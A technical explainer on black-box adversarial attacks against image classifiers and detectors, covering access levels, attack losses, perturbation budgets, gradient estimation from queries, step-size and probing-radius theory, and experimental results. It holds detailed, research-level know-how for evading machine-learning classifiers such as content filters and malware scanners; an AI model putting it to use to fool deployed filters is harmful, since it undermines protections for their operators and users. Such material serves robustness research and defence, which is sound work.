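# Black-box iterative adversarial attacks and the choice of step size

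## What the attacker can see and how an iterative attack works

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer, although a person would still judge it as before. The usual illustration is a photograph whose pixels have each been changed imperceptibly, so that an image classifier puts it in a different class. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea back to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation produces such inputs efficiently. An iterative attack alters the input in many small steps and chooses a new direction before each one. The best step size depends a good deal on what the attacker can learn about the model during the attack.

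A many-class classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. ImageNet, the standard large collection of test photographs, has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, has ten. A detector has two possible outputs, such as real or generated, and usually computes one score s(x), which it compares with a threshold τ. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial filter for pornographic images that returned a single probability per picture. A detector's operator can raise or lower τ without retraining the model. Changing τ shifts the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's decision changes.

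### What comes back from one input

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. What an attacker learns by working with one depends on their level of access to the model.

| Access | What one input yields | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The loss and its slope with respect to each of the 3,072 values | White-box |
| Scores | Ten probabilities, or one score from a detector | Score-based |
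| Labels only | The winning class, or a yes or no from a detector | Label-only |
| Substitute model | Nothing from the target; full gradients from a model the attacker owns | Transfer |

White-box attacks serve mainly to test a system against the worst case. An outsider attacking a commercial service can only send queries, each consisting of one input and the answer it gets back, and services differ in how much they return. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service, it gave confidence scores for only the top classes, and the number of classes varied. Google Photos attached labels without scores. A malware author may be unable to query the victim's scanner at all, and must then rely on the substitute model.

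An attack can need many more queries when the attacker sees less of the model's output. Ilyas and colleagues attacked one ImageNet classifier under three kinds of feedback, each time trying to make it predict a randomly chosen wrong class. With all the class probabilities, they succeeded on 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, they succeeded on 93.6%, using a median of 49,624. With only the top label, they succeeded on 90%, using a median of 2.7 million, though they tested this case on 100 images instead of 1,000.

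Those ratios reflect the algorithms as well as the attacker's access. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK*. They also adapted a strong score-based method to a service that reveals only the top score, but a label-only attack, which ignores that score, mostly beat the adapted method. They had found only one earlier attack designed for services that return a few top scores, though they consider this the most likely setup in deployed systems.

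### The attack loss and the budget

To guide the attack, the attacker needs a measure of progress towards the wrong answer, called the attack loss. This is often the cross-entropy loss used in training, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the true class y. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, so it raises this loss. A targeted attack must produce one particular class, so it lowers the loss for that class instead. For a detector, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

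Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, work with a margin in place of cross-entropy. Let z_k be the score of class k on the altered input x′, y the original class and a the class that a targeted attacker wants. An untargeted attack measures how far the best wrong class is ahead of the original one:

$$S(x') = \max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y$$

A targeted attack measures the lead of the wanted class over its strongest rival:

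$$S(x') = z_a - \max_{k \neq a} z_k$$

Either attack succeeds once S is positive. For a detector that flags inputs scoring above τ, the margin for a flagged input is τ − s(x′). An attacker who sees scores can tell the attack is working when S rises from −0.9 to −0.2. With only labels, the attacker sees just the sign of S, which stays the same until the decision flips, and so learns nothing at first from small steps away from the original image. Many label-only attacks instead start from an image that already produces the wrong answer, however different it looks, and work back towards the original.

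The perturbation budget ε is the largest total change the attacker may make to an image, as measured by a chosen norm. Without a limit, the attacker could substitute another photograph. The ℓ∞ norm measures a change by its largest component, so every value may change by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm measures its Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, so a large change to a few values leaves less of the budget for the others. If all 3,072 values of an image change by 8/255, the image is at the limit of an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and its ℓ2 distance from the original is about 1.74. Neither norm matches human perception well. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, mention attempts to learn the permitted set of changes from human judgements.

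A step may carry the image outside the budget, and projection then returns it to the nearest permitted point. In the ℓ∞ case this means clipping each value separately:

$$\Pi_{x,\epsilon}(x')_i = \min\{x_i + \epsilon,\ \max\{x_i - \epsilon,\ x'_i\}\}$$

In the ℓ2 case, the attack shortens the whole change to length ε and keeps its direction. The attack also clips pixel values to their valid range.

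### From one step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

L is the attack loss, and θ denotes the model's parameters. The gradient has one component for each input value. The sign operation keeps only whether each component is positive or negative, so every input value moves by exactly ε.

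Their explanation of why this works starts from a linear model. If the model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each one stays the same, and images have many inputs. For a linear model, FGSM is the most damaging change the ℓ∞ budget permits. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of them wrong after an FGSM step of 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

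Deep networks are only approximately linear, and a gradient computed at the original image becomes less accurate as the image moves away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore applied FGSM repeatedly with a shorter step and clipped the result each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the procedure as projected gradient descent, PGD, and started it from a random point inside the budget. With η for the length of one step, the update is

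$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^t + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests FGSM and PGD on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist them, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps of size 2, and 45.8% under twenty. Four steps of size 2 are enough to reach the limit of 8, so the further drop between seven and twenty steps must have come from changes in direction within that limit.

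When the model's owner hides the gradient, the attacker loses exactly one term of the PGD formula, ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y). Everything else is still in hand: the current image, the budget, the step length and the projection. A gradient estimate gₜ has to fill the gap:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^t + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(g_t)\right)$$

An attacker with scores can measure the slope along any direction u by querying two points on either side of the current image, a small distance μ away:

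$$\frac{L(x^t + \mu u) - L(x^t - \mu u)}{2\mu}$$

Estimating a single gradient by measuring every coordinate in this way takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and, according to Ilyas and colleagues, 536,406 for the larger images that their ImageNet classifier accepts. They instead used 50 queries per estimate, spread over random directions, and accepted a noisy result. An attacker who sees only labels can sample random points around a point near the decision boundary and average their directions according to which side each lands on. A transfer attack uses the substitute model's exact gradient in place of the target's. Other attacks don't use gₜ and instead try random changes and keep the ones that help, but the attacker still has to choose how large those changes should be.

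### Three lengths that share a name

The formulas above contain three lengths. The perturbation budget ε limits how far the final image may lie from the original. The update step size η is how far the current image moves in one iteration. The probing radius μ is how far from the current image the attacker places test queries, which do not move the image themselves. In the ImageNet experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, ε was 0.05, η was 0.01 and μ was 0.001, so the probing radius was a tenth of the step size and the image could reach the budget limit in five steps.

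"Step size" and "perturbation size" can mean different quantities, depending on the paper. Li and colleagues call FGSM's ε a step size, which is reasonable because FGSM uses its whole budget in one step. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also writes ε for the length of each step in an iterative attack. Goodfellow and colleagues write η for the perturbation itself. Chen and colleagues use "size of random perturbation" to mean the probing radius. The software manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) gives the budget and the step separate names. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Brendel, Rauber and Bethge use ε for a step in their Boundary Attack, a label-only method with no fixed budget. The attack moves sideways along the decision boundary and then a little towards the original image.

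| Work | Budget (ε) | Update step size (η) | Probing radius (μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | ε | α | none |
| *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* | ε | ε_step | none |
| Ilyas and colleagues | ε | η | σ; also μ with labels only |
| Chen and colleagues | none, distance minimised | ξ | δ |
| Brendel and colleagues | none, distance minimised | δ sideways, ε towards the original | none |

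For the same 3,072-value image, with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 and a step of η = 1/255, each sign step moves every value by one pixel level, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.22. Starting from the original image, a value needs at least ε/η = 8 steps to reach the edge of the budget, and eight are enough only if they all go in the same direction. If one step goes the wrong way, the value needs ten, nine forward and one back. Kurakin and colleagues used this step size and set the number of iterations to min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), with ε in pixel levels. For a budget of 8 that gives ten iterations, so each value can take one wrong step and still reach the edge.

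With true gradients that may be enough slack. Estimated gradients have many more wrong signs, and sign steps can also oscillate when they are too long. At 50 queries per estimate, eight steps take 400 queries; with the coordinate-by-coordinate method they take 49,152. Doubling η to 2/255 halves either total, but it also doubles the distance that each wrong sign moves its value. In any case, the minimum is a poor guide to how many queries an attack actually uses. Ilyas and colleagues could have crossed their perturbation limit in five steps, or 250 queries, yet their median of 11,550 queries corresponds to 231 steps. Changing μ affects the quality of the direction but not the minimum number of steps. A wide radius averages over curvature in the loss, while a very narrow one can leave a label-only attacker with nearly all probes on the same side of the boundary.

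### Setting the step and scoring the attack

There are three common ways to set η without seeing the gradient. A step schedule fixes the lengths in advance, either keeping η constant or shrinking it over the iterations. A success-rate rule, as in the Boundary Attack, lengthens the step when many recent trials succeed and shortens it when few do. A line search tries several lengths along one direction, using one query for each, and keeps one that passes a test. Attacks can combine these methods. For example, Chen and colleagues start each search from a length set by a schedule and halve it until the model gives the wrong answer at the new point.

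Researchers compare results mainly by success rate and query count. The success rate is the share of images for which the attack produces the wrong answer, within ε, before it reaches a query limit. The limit represents real constraints such as price. The image filter that Ilyas and colleagues describe cost upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Researchers usually report a median query count with the success rate, but a median over successful runs alone can mislead because it leaves out the images on which the attack used all its queries and failed.

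The other measure, the distance reached after a given number of queries, suits attacks that begin with a wrong answer and then shrink the change to the image. It is usually reported as a median over images. On a CIFAR-10 network, the untargeted attack of Chen and colleagues reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack reached 2.78 and 0.27, so its distance was about five times as large after 1,000 queries and about twice as large after 20,000. Counting the images within a fixed distance turns this measure back into a success rate, and Chen and colleagues report both.

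Neither measure counts the work done by a pure transfer attack, which sends the target nothing until the final image is ready. Papers usually compare such attacks after equal numbers of iterations on the substitute model. Suya and colleagues prefer to compare them after equal computing time, which lets an attack with faster iterations run more of them and sometimes reach a higher success rate.

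## How far to step when the gradient is only estimated

An attacker who has to estimate the gradient from query answers should take shorter steps than one who can compute it. Most of each estimate is random error, so a long step moves the image far in directions that don't help the attack. Optimisation theory quantifies how much shorter the steps should be. Nesterov's *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011) proved the results that much later work builds on, and a journal version with Vladimir Spokoiny followed in 2017. The idea of moving along random directions is much older, as the survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) points out.

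In this section, f is the attack loss, which the attacker tries to lower. One choice is f = −S, where S is the margin, and the attack then succeeds when f falls below zero. The input has d values, and the gradient ∇f has length G. The letter L, which stood for the loss earlier, now stands for a limit on curvature.

### The averaged estimate and its best step

Many score-based attacks probe along random Gaussian directions. Each direction u is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, so every input value gets its own random push. The attacker queries the current image x and m points around it, then computes

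$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) describes this estimator as widely used. It is one-sided and uses m + 1 queries. The two-sided version, with a probe on either side of x, uses 2m.

When μ is very small, each fraction is the slope of f along one direction. Two exact answers measure that slope as accurately as the attacker likes, a point that *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) builds on. The error in g comes from having sampled only m directions out of a d-dimensional space. Averaged over all possible draws, g equals the true gradient, but any single g is much too long. To see by how much, choose axes so that the gradient lies along the first one. A single direction then contributes G·u₁·u, where u₁ is the first component of u, and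 the squared length of this vector is G²u₁²(u₁² + … + u_d²). The average of u₁⁴ is 3 and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, which makes (d + 2)G² in total. With m independent directions the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 = \left(1+\frac{d+1}{m}\right)G^2$$

The derivation also needs an assumption about f. Its gradient is L-Lipschitz if moving the image by some distance never changes the gradient by more than L times that distance. Such a function obeys the descent inequality:

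$$f(x-\eta g)\ \le\ f(x)-\eta\,\nabla f\cdot g+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\|g\|^2$$

Averaging over the random directions gives

$$\mathbb{E}f(x-\eta g)\ \le\ f(x)-\eta G^2+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\left(1+\frac{d+1}{m}\right)G^2$$

The gain grows in proportion to η and the penalty in proportion to η². Their difference is largest at

$$\eta^*=\frac{1}{L\left(1+\frac{d+1}{m}\right)}$$

Lin, Song and Xu (2025) derive the same formula in *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization*. With the true gradient, the bracketed term is 1 and the best step is 1/L.

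For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. With m = 50 directions, the bracket is 1 + 3,073/50, or about 62.5, so η has to be about 62 times smaller than with the true gradient. The guaranteed decrease per step shrinks by the same factor. The image moves only about eight times less far, because g is about √62.5 ≈ 7.9 times as long as the true gradient, so an attack that rescales every update to a fixed length needs a step about eight times shorter. For a sign step, the factor is closer to ten. If all the gradient's components had the same size, an estimate from 50 directions would get about 55% of the signs right and 45% wrong, for a net agreement of 10%.

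A step of κ times the best length achieves κ(2 − κ) of the best guaranteed decrease. Half the best length gives 75% of that decrease, and a tenth gives 19%. At twice the best length the guaranteed decrease is zero, and beyond that the loss may rise on average. For an attacker who isn't sure of L, a step that is too short is therefore safer than one that is too long.

Nesterov's step for one direction at a time is 1/(4(d + 4)L), about a quarter of what the formula gives for m = 1. His proof allows a positive probing radius and uses looser bounds. On a standard test function, his method needed 31,055 blocks of d iterations to reach an accuracy that ordinary gradient descent reached in 7,654 iterations. He suspected that the short step explained the fourfold difference, but kept it because he had no proof for a longer one.

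### Progress per query

Using more directions allows a longer step but requires more queries. The table shows, for d = 3,072, how many queries it takes for the guaranteed decreases to add up to the guaranteed decrease from a single step along the true gradient.

| Directions m | Best step, relative to 1/L | Queries, one-sided | Queries, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3,074 | 6,148 | 6,148 |
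| 10 | 1/308 | 3,391 | 6,166 |
| 50 | 1/62 | 3,185 | 6,246 |
| 500 | 1/7 | 3,580 | 7,146 |
| 3,072 | 1/2 | 6,147 | 12,290 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that an attacker who averages should always use one direction per step, but they count only directions, not the query at x. For two-sided estimates their conclusion holds, though 50 directions are only 1.6% worse than one. For one-sided estimates, the extra query means that using one direction per step takes almost twice as many queries as necessary. The best number of directions is then √(d + 1), about 55, and any number from 10 to 500 works nearly as well.

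They also tested a cleverer way of combining the answers, which finds the part of the gradient that lies within the sampled directions and allows a step of 1/L. It helps when m is a sizeable fraction of d, but with 50 directions out of 3,072 it improves the guaranteed decrease by less than 2%, because random directions in a space that large are already almost perpendicular to each other.

None of these choices removes the factor d. Measuring every coordinate separately takes 3,073 one-sided queries and yields the full gradient, which is slightly better than any row in the table. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching lower bound. For smooth convex functions at moderate accuracy, no method that uses only exact function values can avoid the factor d in the worst case.

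Real attacks do far better than this. The median ImageNet attack of Ilyas and colleagues used about 2% of the queries that they put on a single coordinate-by-coordinate gradient. One possible reason is that the worst case assumes the loss is equally curved in all d directions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability*, replaced that assumption with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue λ is the curvature in the most curved direction, and its trace Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. With true gradients, iterations near a minimum stay stable up to η = 2/λ. With one random two-sided direction per step, the limit η_max satisfies

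$$\frac{2}{\mathrm{Tr}(H)+2\lambda}\ \le\ \eta_{\max}\ \le\ \frac{2}{\mathrm{Tr}(H)}$$

If all 3,072 directions are equally curved, the trace is 3,072λ and the step again has to shrink by a factor of about d. If a few directions hold most of the curvature and the trace is only 50λ, the step has to shrink about 50-fold. Song and colleagues saw the trace settle just below 2/η when they trained a small image network on CIFAR-10. They measured curvature with respect to the network's weights, and the curvature of an attack loss with respect to pixels could be distributed quite differently. Gasnikov and colleagues also treat a low effective dimension as a hypothesis, which they use to explain why such methods can fine-tune language models.

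Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, raises the stability limit on step size when the gradient is exact, but makes long steps riskier when the gradient is estimated from random directions. Song and colleagues find that the upper limit then falls to 2(1 − β)/Tr(H), where β is the share carried over. At the common setting of β = 0.9, this is a tenth of the limit without momentum.

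### How far away to probe

Everything so far assumed a vanishingly small μ. At a real distance the measured slope also picks up curvature:

$$\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}=u\cdot\nabla f+\frac{\mu}{2}\,u^{\top}Hu+\dots$$

When many directions share the curvature, the second term is close to its average of μTr(H)/2 for every u, so it adds nearly the same error to every measured slope. On a quadratic loss these errors would cancel over infinitely many draws, since u and −u are equally likely, but they don't cancel over 50. True slopes have a typical size of G, so the error is usually larger than the true slope once μ exceeds roughly 2G/Tr(H). A two-sided estimate removes this term because the curvature changes the loss equally at both ends.

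Some bias remains with either version, because the average estimate is the gradient of a blurred copy of f. If one knows only L, Nesterov's bound on the bias is μL(d + 3)^{3/2}/2. If the second derivatives are also Lipschitz with constant L₂, the bound is μ²L₂(d + 4)²/6, which falls faster as μ shrinks.

Hayes (2018), in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect on attacks using 1,000 ImageNet-like images, a budget of 0.05 and a limit of one million queries. Each attack tried to make the classifier predict the class it considered least likely. The directions had components of +1 or −1 instead of Gaussian draws, which made little difference in his other tests.

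| Probing radius μ | One-sided: success | Median queries | Two-sided: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.88% | 50,206 | 100% | 14,586 |
| 0.001 | 91.59% | 23,816 | 100% | 17,442 |
| 0.0001 | 99.89% | 10,244 | 100% | 19,916 |

At the smallest radius, the one-sided attack used about half as many queries, as expected, since it needs fewer per direction. At the largest radius, it nearly always failed. The two-sided attack worked at all three radii and used somewhat fewer queries at the wider ones. Two-sided probes also have limits. When Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) raised μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, the failure rate of one gradient-estimating attack rose from 5.1% to 22.8%.

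Theory alone would favour a tiny radius. To bring a convex loss within a of its minimum, Nesterov needs

$$\mu\ \le\ \frac{5}{3(d+4)}\sqrt{\frac{a}{2L}}$$

For d = 3,072, L = 1 and a = 0.01, this is about 0.00004. In his tests, a radius of 0.0000089 worked as well as exact slopes, but he had nearly exact function values. Dividing by the radius μ magnifies any error in the scores, so *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) treats the radius as a parameter to tune. The best radius is larger when a defender adds noise to the queries.

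Rounding has a similar effect. Suppose a service reports probabilities to two decimals, and the true probability of the original class is 0.9324, which it reports as 0.93. Suppose also that G = 1, so the slope along a random direction is a normal draw with standard deviation 1. The report changes only if the probability reaches 0.935 or drops below 0.925. With μ = 0.001, a probe can change it only if the slope is steeper than 2.6, which is true of fewer than 1% of directions. If an attacker sends 50 two-sided pairs, the chance that at least one pair returns two different numbers is only about 37%. If none does, the estimate is exactly zero and the image can't move. With μ = 0.01, about 80% of the pairs differ. Rounding can be a bigger problem at the start of an attack. If the service reports 0.9986 as 1.00, the report doesn't change until the probability falls below 0.995.

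In a one-sided estimate, the best probe radius μ balances rounding error against curvature error. If ρ is the rounding unit and K is the curvature uᵀHu along the probe, rounding can change the estimated slope by up to ρ/μ, and curvature adds an error of μK/2. The total error is smallest at μ = √(2ρ/K), where it equals √(2ρK). With ρ = 0.01 and K = 1, the best radius is 0.14, and the error is up to 0.14 on a typical slope of 1. Reporting the score to two more decimals would reduce both the radius and the error tenfold.

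### Random search and the one-fifth rule

Random search tries random changes to the image and uses one query per change to check whether f has fallen, so it needs no gradient estimate. If f has fallen, the changed image becomes the next image, so the probing radius and the step size are the same quantity.

The standard way to find the best length is to study a round quadratic bowl, f(x) = ‖x‖², from a point at distance r from the minimum. Let the trial change be su, with u a Gaussian direction, and let u₁ be the component of u that points towards the minimum. In high dimensions ‖u‖² is very nearly d, so the new squared distance is close to

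$$r^2-2rs\,u_1+s^2d$$

The trial succeeds if this is less than r², that is, if u₁ > sd/(2r). The chance of success is 1 − Φ(t), where t = sd/(2r) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Very short steps succeed about half the time but gain little. Long steps almost always fail, because sideways movement in d − 1 directions outweighs any movement towards the minimum.

Counting failures as zero progress, the average reduction in distance per trial is

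$$\frac{r}{d}\cdot 2t\,\big[\varphi(t)-t\,(1-\Phi(t))\big]$$

where φ is the normal density. Setting the derivative to zero gives φ(t) = 2t(1 − Φ(t)), which holds at t ≈ 0.612. The whole trial has length s√d = 2tr/√d, or about 1.22r/√d, and 27% of such trials succeed. Shir (2026), in *The Quantum Sphere*, gives the constants as 1.2240 for the length and 0.2025 for the average gain.

| Success rate | Trial length, in units of r/√d | Average gain per trial, in units of r/d |
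|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.144 |
| 27% | 1.22 | 0.203 |
| 20% | 1.68 | 0.188 |
| 5% | 3.29 | 0.069 |

On a CIFAR-10 image, the best trial step for random search is about 2.2% of the distance to the minimum, and halving that distance takes about 10,500 queries. With exact scores and 50 directions, a two-sided gradient estimate gains about 0.25r/d per query on the same bowl, and a one-sided estimate gains about 0.48r/d. Random search loses surprisingly little efficiency, considering that it uses only the order of two scores and not their difference.

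The attacker doesn't know r, so they can't use the formula for the step length directly, but they can easily observe the success rate. If far more than a quarter of trials succeed, the steps are too short, and if hardly any do, they are too long. According to *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013), three groups arrived at this idea independently, namely Rechenberg with evolution strategies, Devroye, and Schumer and Steiglitz (1968) with adaptive random search. Rechenberg's version, the one-fifth success rule, aims for a 20% success rate. This is a compromise between the 27% that is best on the bowl and the lower rate that suits a corridor, a function on which the search has to advance along a narrow channel. On the bowl, aiming for 20% reduces progress by only about 7%.

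The first implementations counted successes over several iterations before adjusting the step size, according to *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018). A simpler version adjusts it after every trial, multiplying s by a factor A > 1 after a success and by A^(−1/4) after a failure. Four failures therefore undo one success, and the step size stays level when a fifth of trials succeed. In practice, the success rate ends up slightly below a fifth. According to *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013), this is because the step size must keep shrinking as the search approaches the minimum, and it shrinks only while fewer than a fifth of trials succeed.

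*Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) derives the same success formula, as an approximation, for a wider class of smooth functions than the bowl. For a general quadratic loss, the best s is about 1.22G/Tr(H), provided the curvature is similar along all the random trial directions. If the loss is close to linear, about half of all trials succeed whatever their length, so the rule keeps lengthening the step until curvature or the perturbation budget limits it.

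### Trying several lengths along one direction

An attacker with a gradient estimate can also find η by step halving, a form of backtracking line search. The usual test for accepting a length is the Armijo condition:

$$f(x-\eta g)\ \le\ f(x)-c\,\eta\,\nabla f\cdot g$$

Here c is a constant between 0 and 1. If the slope at x stayed constant along the step, f would fall by η∇f·g, and the condition requires at least a fraction c of that decrease. With the true gradient, the descent inequality guarantees that every η up to 2(1 − c)/L satisfies the condition. An attacker who starts with a larger η and halves it until the condition holds therefore ends with η above (1 − c)/L, without ever learning L.

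Textbook code for backtracking line search usually computes ∇f·g as ‖g‖². This is correct when g is the gradient, but when g is estimated from 50 directions in 3,072 dimensions, ‖g‖² is on average 62 times too large. With c = 0.1, the sufficient-decrease test then requires six times the decrease predicted from the slope. On a convex loss, hardly any step passes, so the search keeps halving the step size. A much smaller c, such as 0.0001, avoids this.

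A better remedy is to use ∇f·g in the test. This needs no extra measurements, because when μ is small, ∇f·g equals the average of the squares of the m slopes that the attacker has already measured. With c = 1/2, halving from a long step then ends between half the best step and the best step, where the guaranteed decrease is at least about 75% of the maximum. The search also responds to the actual curvature along g, so it can accept longer steps than the worst-case L would allow.

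Noise affects the test most when the steps are short. If each score can be wrong by up to e, the measured difference can be wrong by up to 2e, while the decrease that the test requires shrinks in proportion to η. After a few halvings, the result depends mostly on chance. A wrong rejection leads to another halving, which makes the next test less reliable, and a wrong acceptance may raise the loss. Adding 2e to the right-hand side prevents wrong rejections, but a step that passes can then raise the true loss by almost 4e.

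Scores rounded to two decimals have e = 0.005. With G = L = 1 and 50 directions, the best step lowers f by about 0.008 on average, which is less than the 0.01 gap between adjacent rounded scores. With random search on the round bowl with the same G and L, a successful trial of the best length lowers f by only about 0.0002, so almost every trial returns the same score as before. Both methods need longer steps with rounded scores than with exact ones.

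Testing a step length takes one query, whereas estimating a new step direction takes m + 1 with one-sided differences or 2m with two-sided ones. The score at the accepted point also serves as f(x) in the next one-sided estimate, so only the rejected lengths add queries. Trying four lengths therefore raises the queries per iteration from 51 to 54 when m = 50, but from two to five when m = 1. With m = 50, the three extra queries are easily worthwhile if the alternative is a fixed step ten times too short, which would lose 81% of the guaranteed decrease. With m = 1, a success-rate rule usually corrects the length in fewer queries.

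### Where the theory stops applying

The descent inequality assumes that the image moves by the full step −ηg. Once some pixel values reach the edge of the perturbation budget, projection cancels part of the step, and the inequality no longer guarantees the predicted decrease. Nesterov allows for projection only when the loss is convex, which a neural network's loss is not. Qin and colleagues prove a bound for attacks on non-convex losses, but they measure progress by how small the gradient of a smoothed loss becomes. That can be the wrong measure when the perturbation is limited, because the best permitted image often sits at the edge of the budget with a gradient still pointing outwards.

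Many image networks also have no finite L. Their units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the network's raw class scores are piecewise linear and the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Nesterov avoids this problem by analysing the blurred loss that the probes measure. If f never changes faster than L₀ per unit of distance, the blurred loss has a curvature limit of 2√d·L₀/μ. Halving the probing radius μ doubles this limit and halves the safe step, so the attacker can no longer choose μ and η separately.

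The bounds for this case are very loose. For non-convex, non-smooth losses, the bound on the number of queries grows with d³ in both Nesterov's analysis and that of Qin and colleagues. For a CIFAR-10 image, d³ is 29 billion, so attacks that succeed after a few thousand queries are clearly not meeting the worst case.

The attack is over as soon as f drops below zero, so the attacker doesn't need to find a minimum. The convergence theorem for HopSkipJumpAttack concerns a different goal, the distance to the original image. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a direction has to be to push f below zero. They took a single sign step of 0.05, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the input values and a random sign for the rest, so about 60% of all signs were right. The classifier got more than 60% of the resulting images wrong.

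Suppose the loss f is nearly linear and starts at 0.5, G is 1, and the ℓ2 budget is 1.74. An estimate from 50 directions has only about an eighth of its length along the true gradient, so the attack would have to follow it for a distance of 4 to reach the boundary, far more than the budget allows. Six such estimates, each followed for an equal distance, are enough to cross the boundary within the budget, because their components along the gradient add up while their errors, which are almost perpendicular to one another, partly average out. This takes about 300 queries, and each step is up to 0.68 long. An attacker who allowed for a curvature of L = 1 would take steps of 0.13.

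## Experiments on classifiers that return scores

Experiments on image classifiers support the theoretical case for taking many short steps along rough gradient estimates. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) compared single-step and iterative attacks on ResNet-32, a CIFAR-10 network, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8 levels. The gradient was estimated in two ways. The exact method probes each of the 3,072 values on both sides, which takes 6,144 queries. The other splits the values into random groups of eight, shifts each group together and assigns one slope to all eight values, which takes 768 queries. The single-step attack then moves every value by 8 levels at once. The iterative attack moves every value by 1 level, estimates the gradient again and repeats this up to ten times.

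| Untargeted attack | Queries | Success | Average ℓ2 change, in pixel levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, exact gradient | 6,144 | 86.0% | 410 |
| One step, grouped gradient | 768 | 66.8% | 403 |
| Ten steps, exact gradient | 61,440 | 100% | 66 |
| Ten steps, grouped gradient | 7,680 | 99.0% | 81 |

Ten steps with grouped gradient estimates took only a quarter more queries than one step with the exact gradient, and raised the success rate from 86% to 99%. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, going from one exact step to ten grouped steps raised the success rate from 23% to 97%.

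The iterative attack also changed the images far less. Changing every pixel value by 1 level gives an ℓ2 distance of 55, so the average distance of 66 suggests that the attack stopped changing an image once its class had changed, usually after one or two steps.

Iterating helped most against a network trained on single-step adversarial examples. With exact gradients, one step fooled that network on 8.5% of images and ten steps fooled it on all of them. Against a network trained on iterative examples, iterating raised the success rate only from 47.5% to 54.6%.

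These comparisons don't isolate the step length, because the two attacks also differ in how often they estimate the gradient. Bhagoji and colleagues chose a step of 1 level and ten iterations because these worked well and ran quickly. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) probes a single random direction per step, so its estimates are nearly all error. It took about 4,000 steps with η set to 0.02 levels and reached 88% success. Its convergence was much more sensitive to both the step size and the probing radius than that of the other estimates.

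### Moving one value at a time

*ZOO* (2017) describes an attack that picks a pixel value at random, measures the loss with that value slightly raised and slightly lowered, and then changes only that value. These two losses and the loss at the current image give the slope and curvature along that coordinate. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to get the distance to the bottom of a parabola through the three points. In principle, this removes the need to choose a step size.

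The alternative is ADAM, an optimiser common in neural-network training. It keeps running averages of the slope and the squared slope, and moves the value by η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. The first time ADAM updates a value, this ratio is +1 or −1, so the value moves by η however steep the loss is.

In the experiments, ADAM with a chosen η was faster than Newton's method. One plausible reason is that the attack loss uses the network's raw class scores, which are often piecewise linear. The curvature is then zero almost everywhere, so Newton's step is undefined. Where the curvature is negative, Newton's step points toward higher loss.

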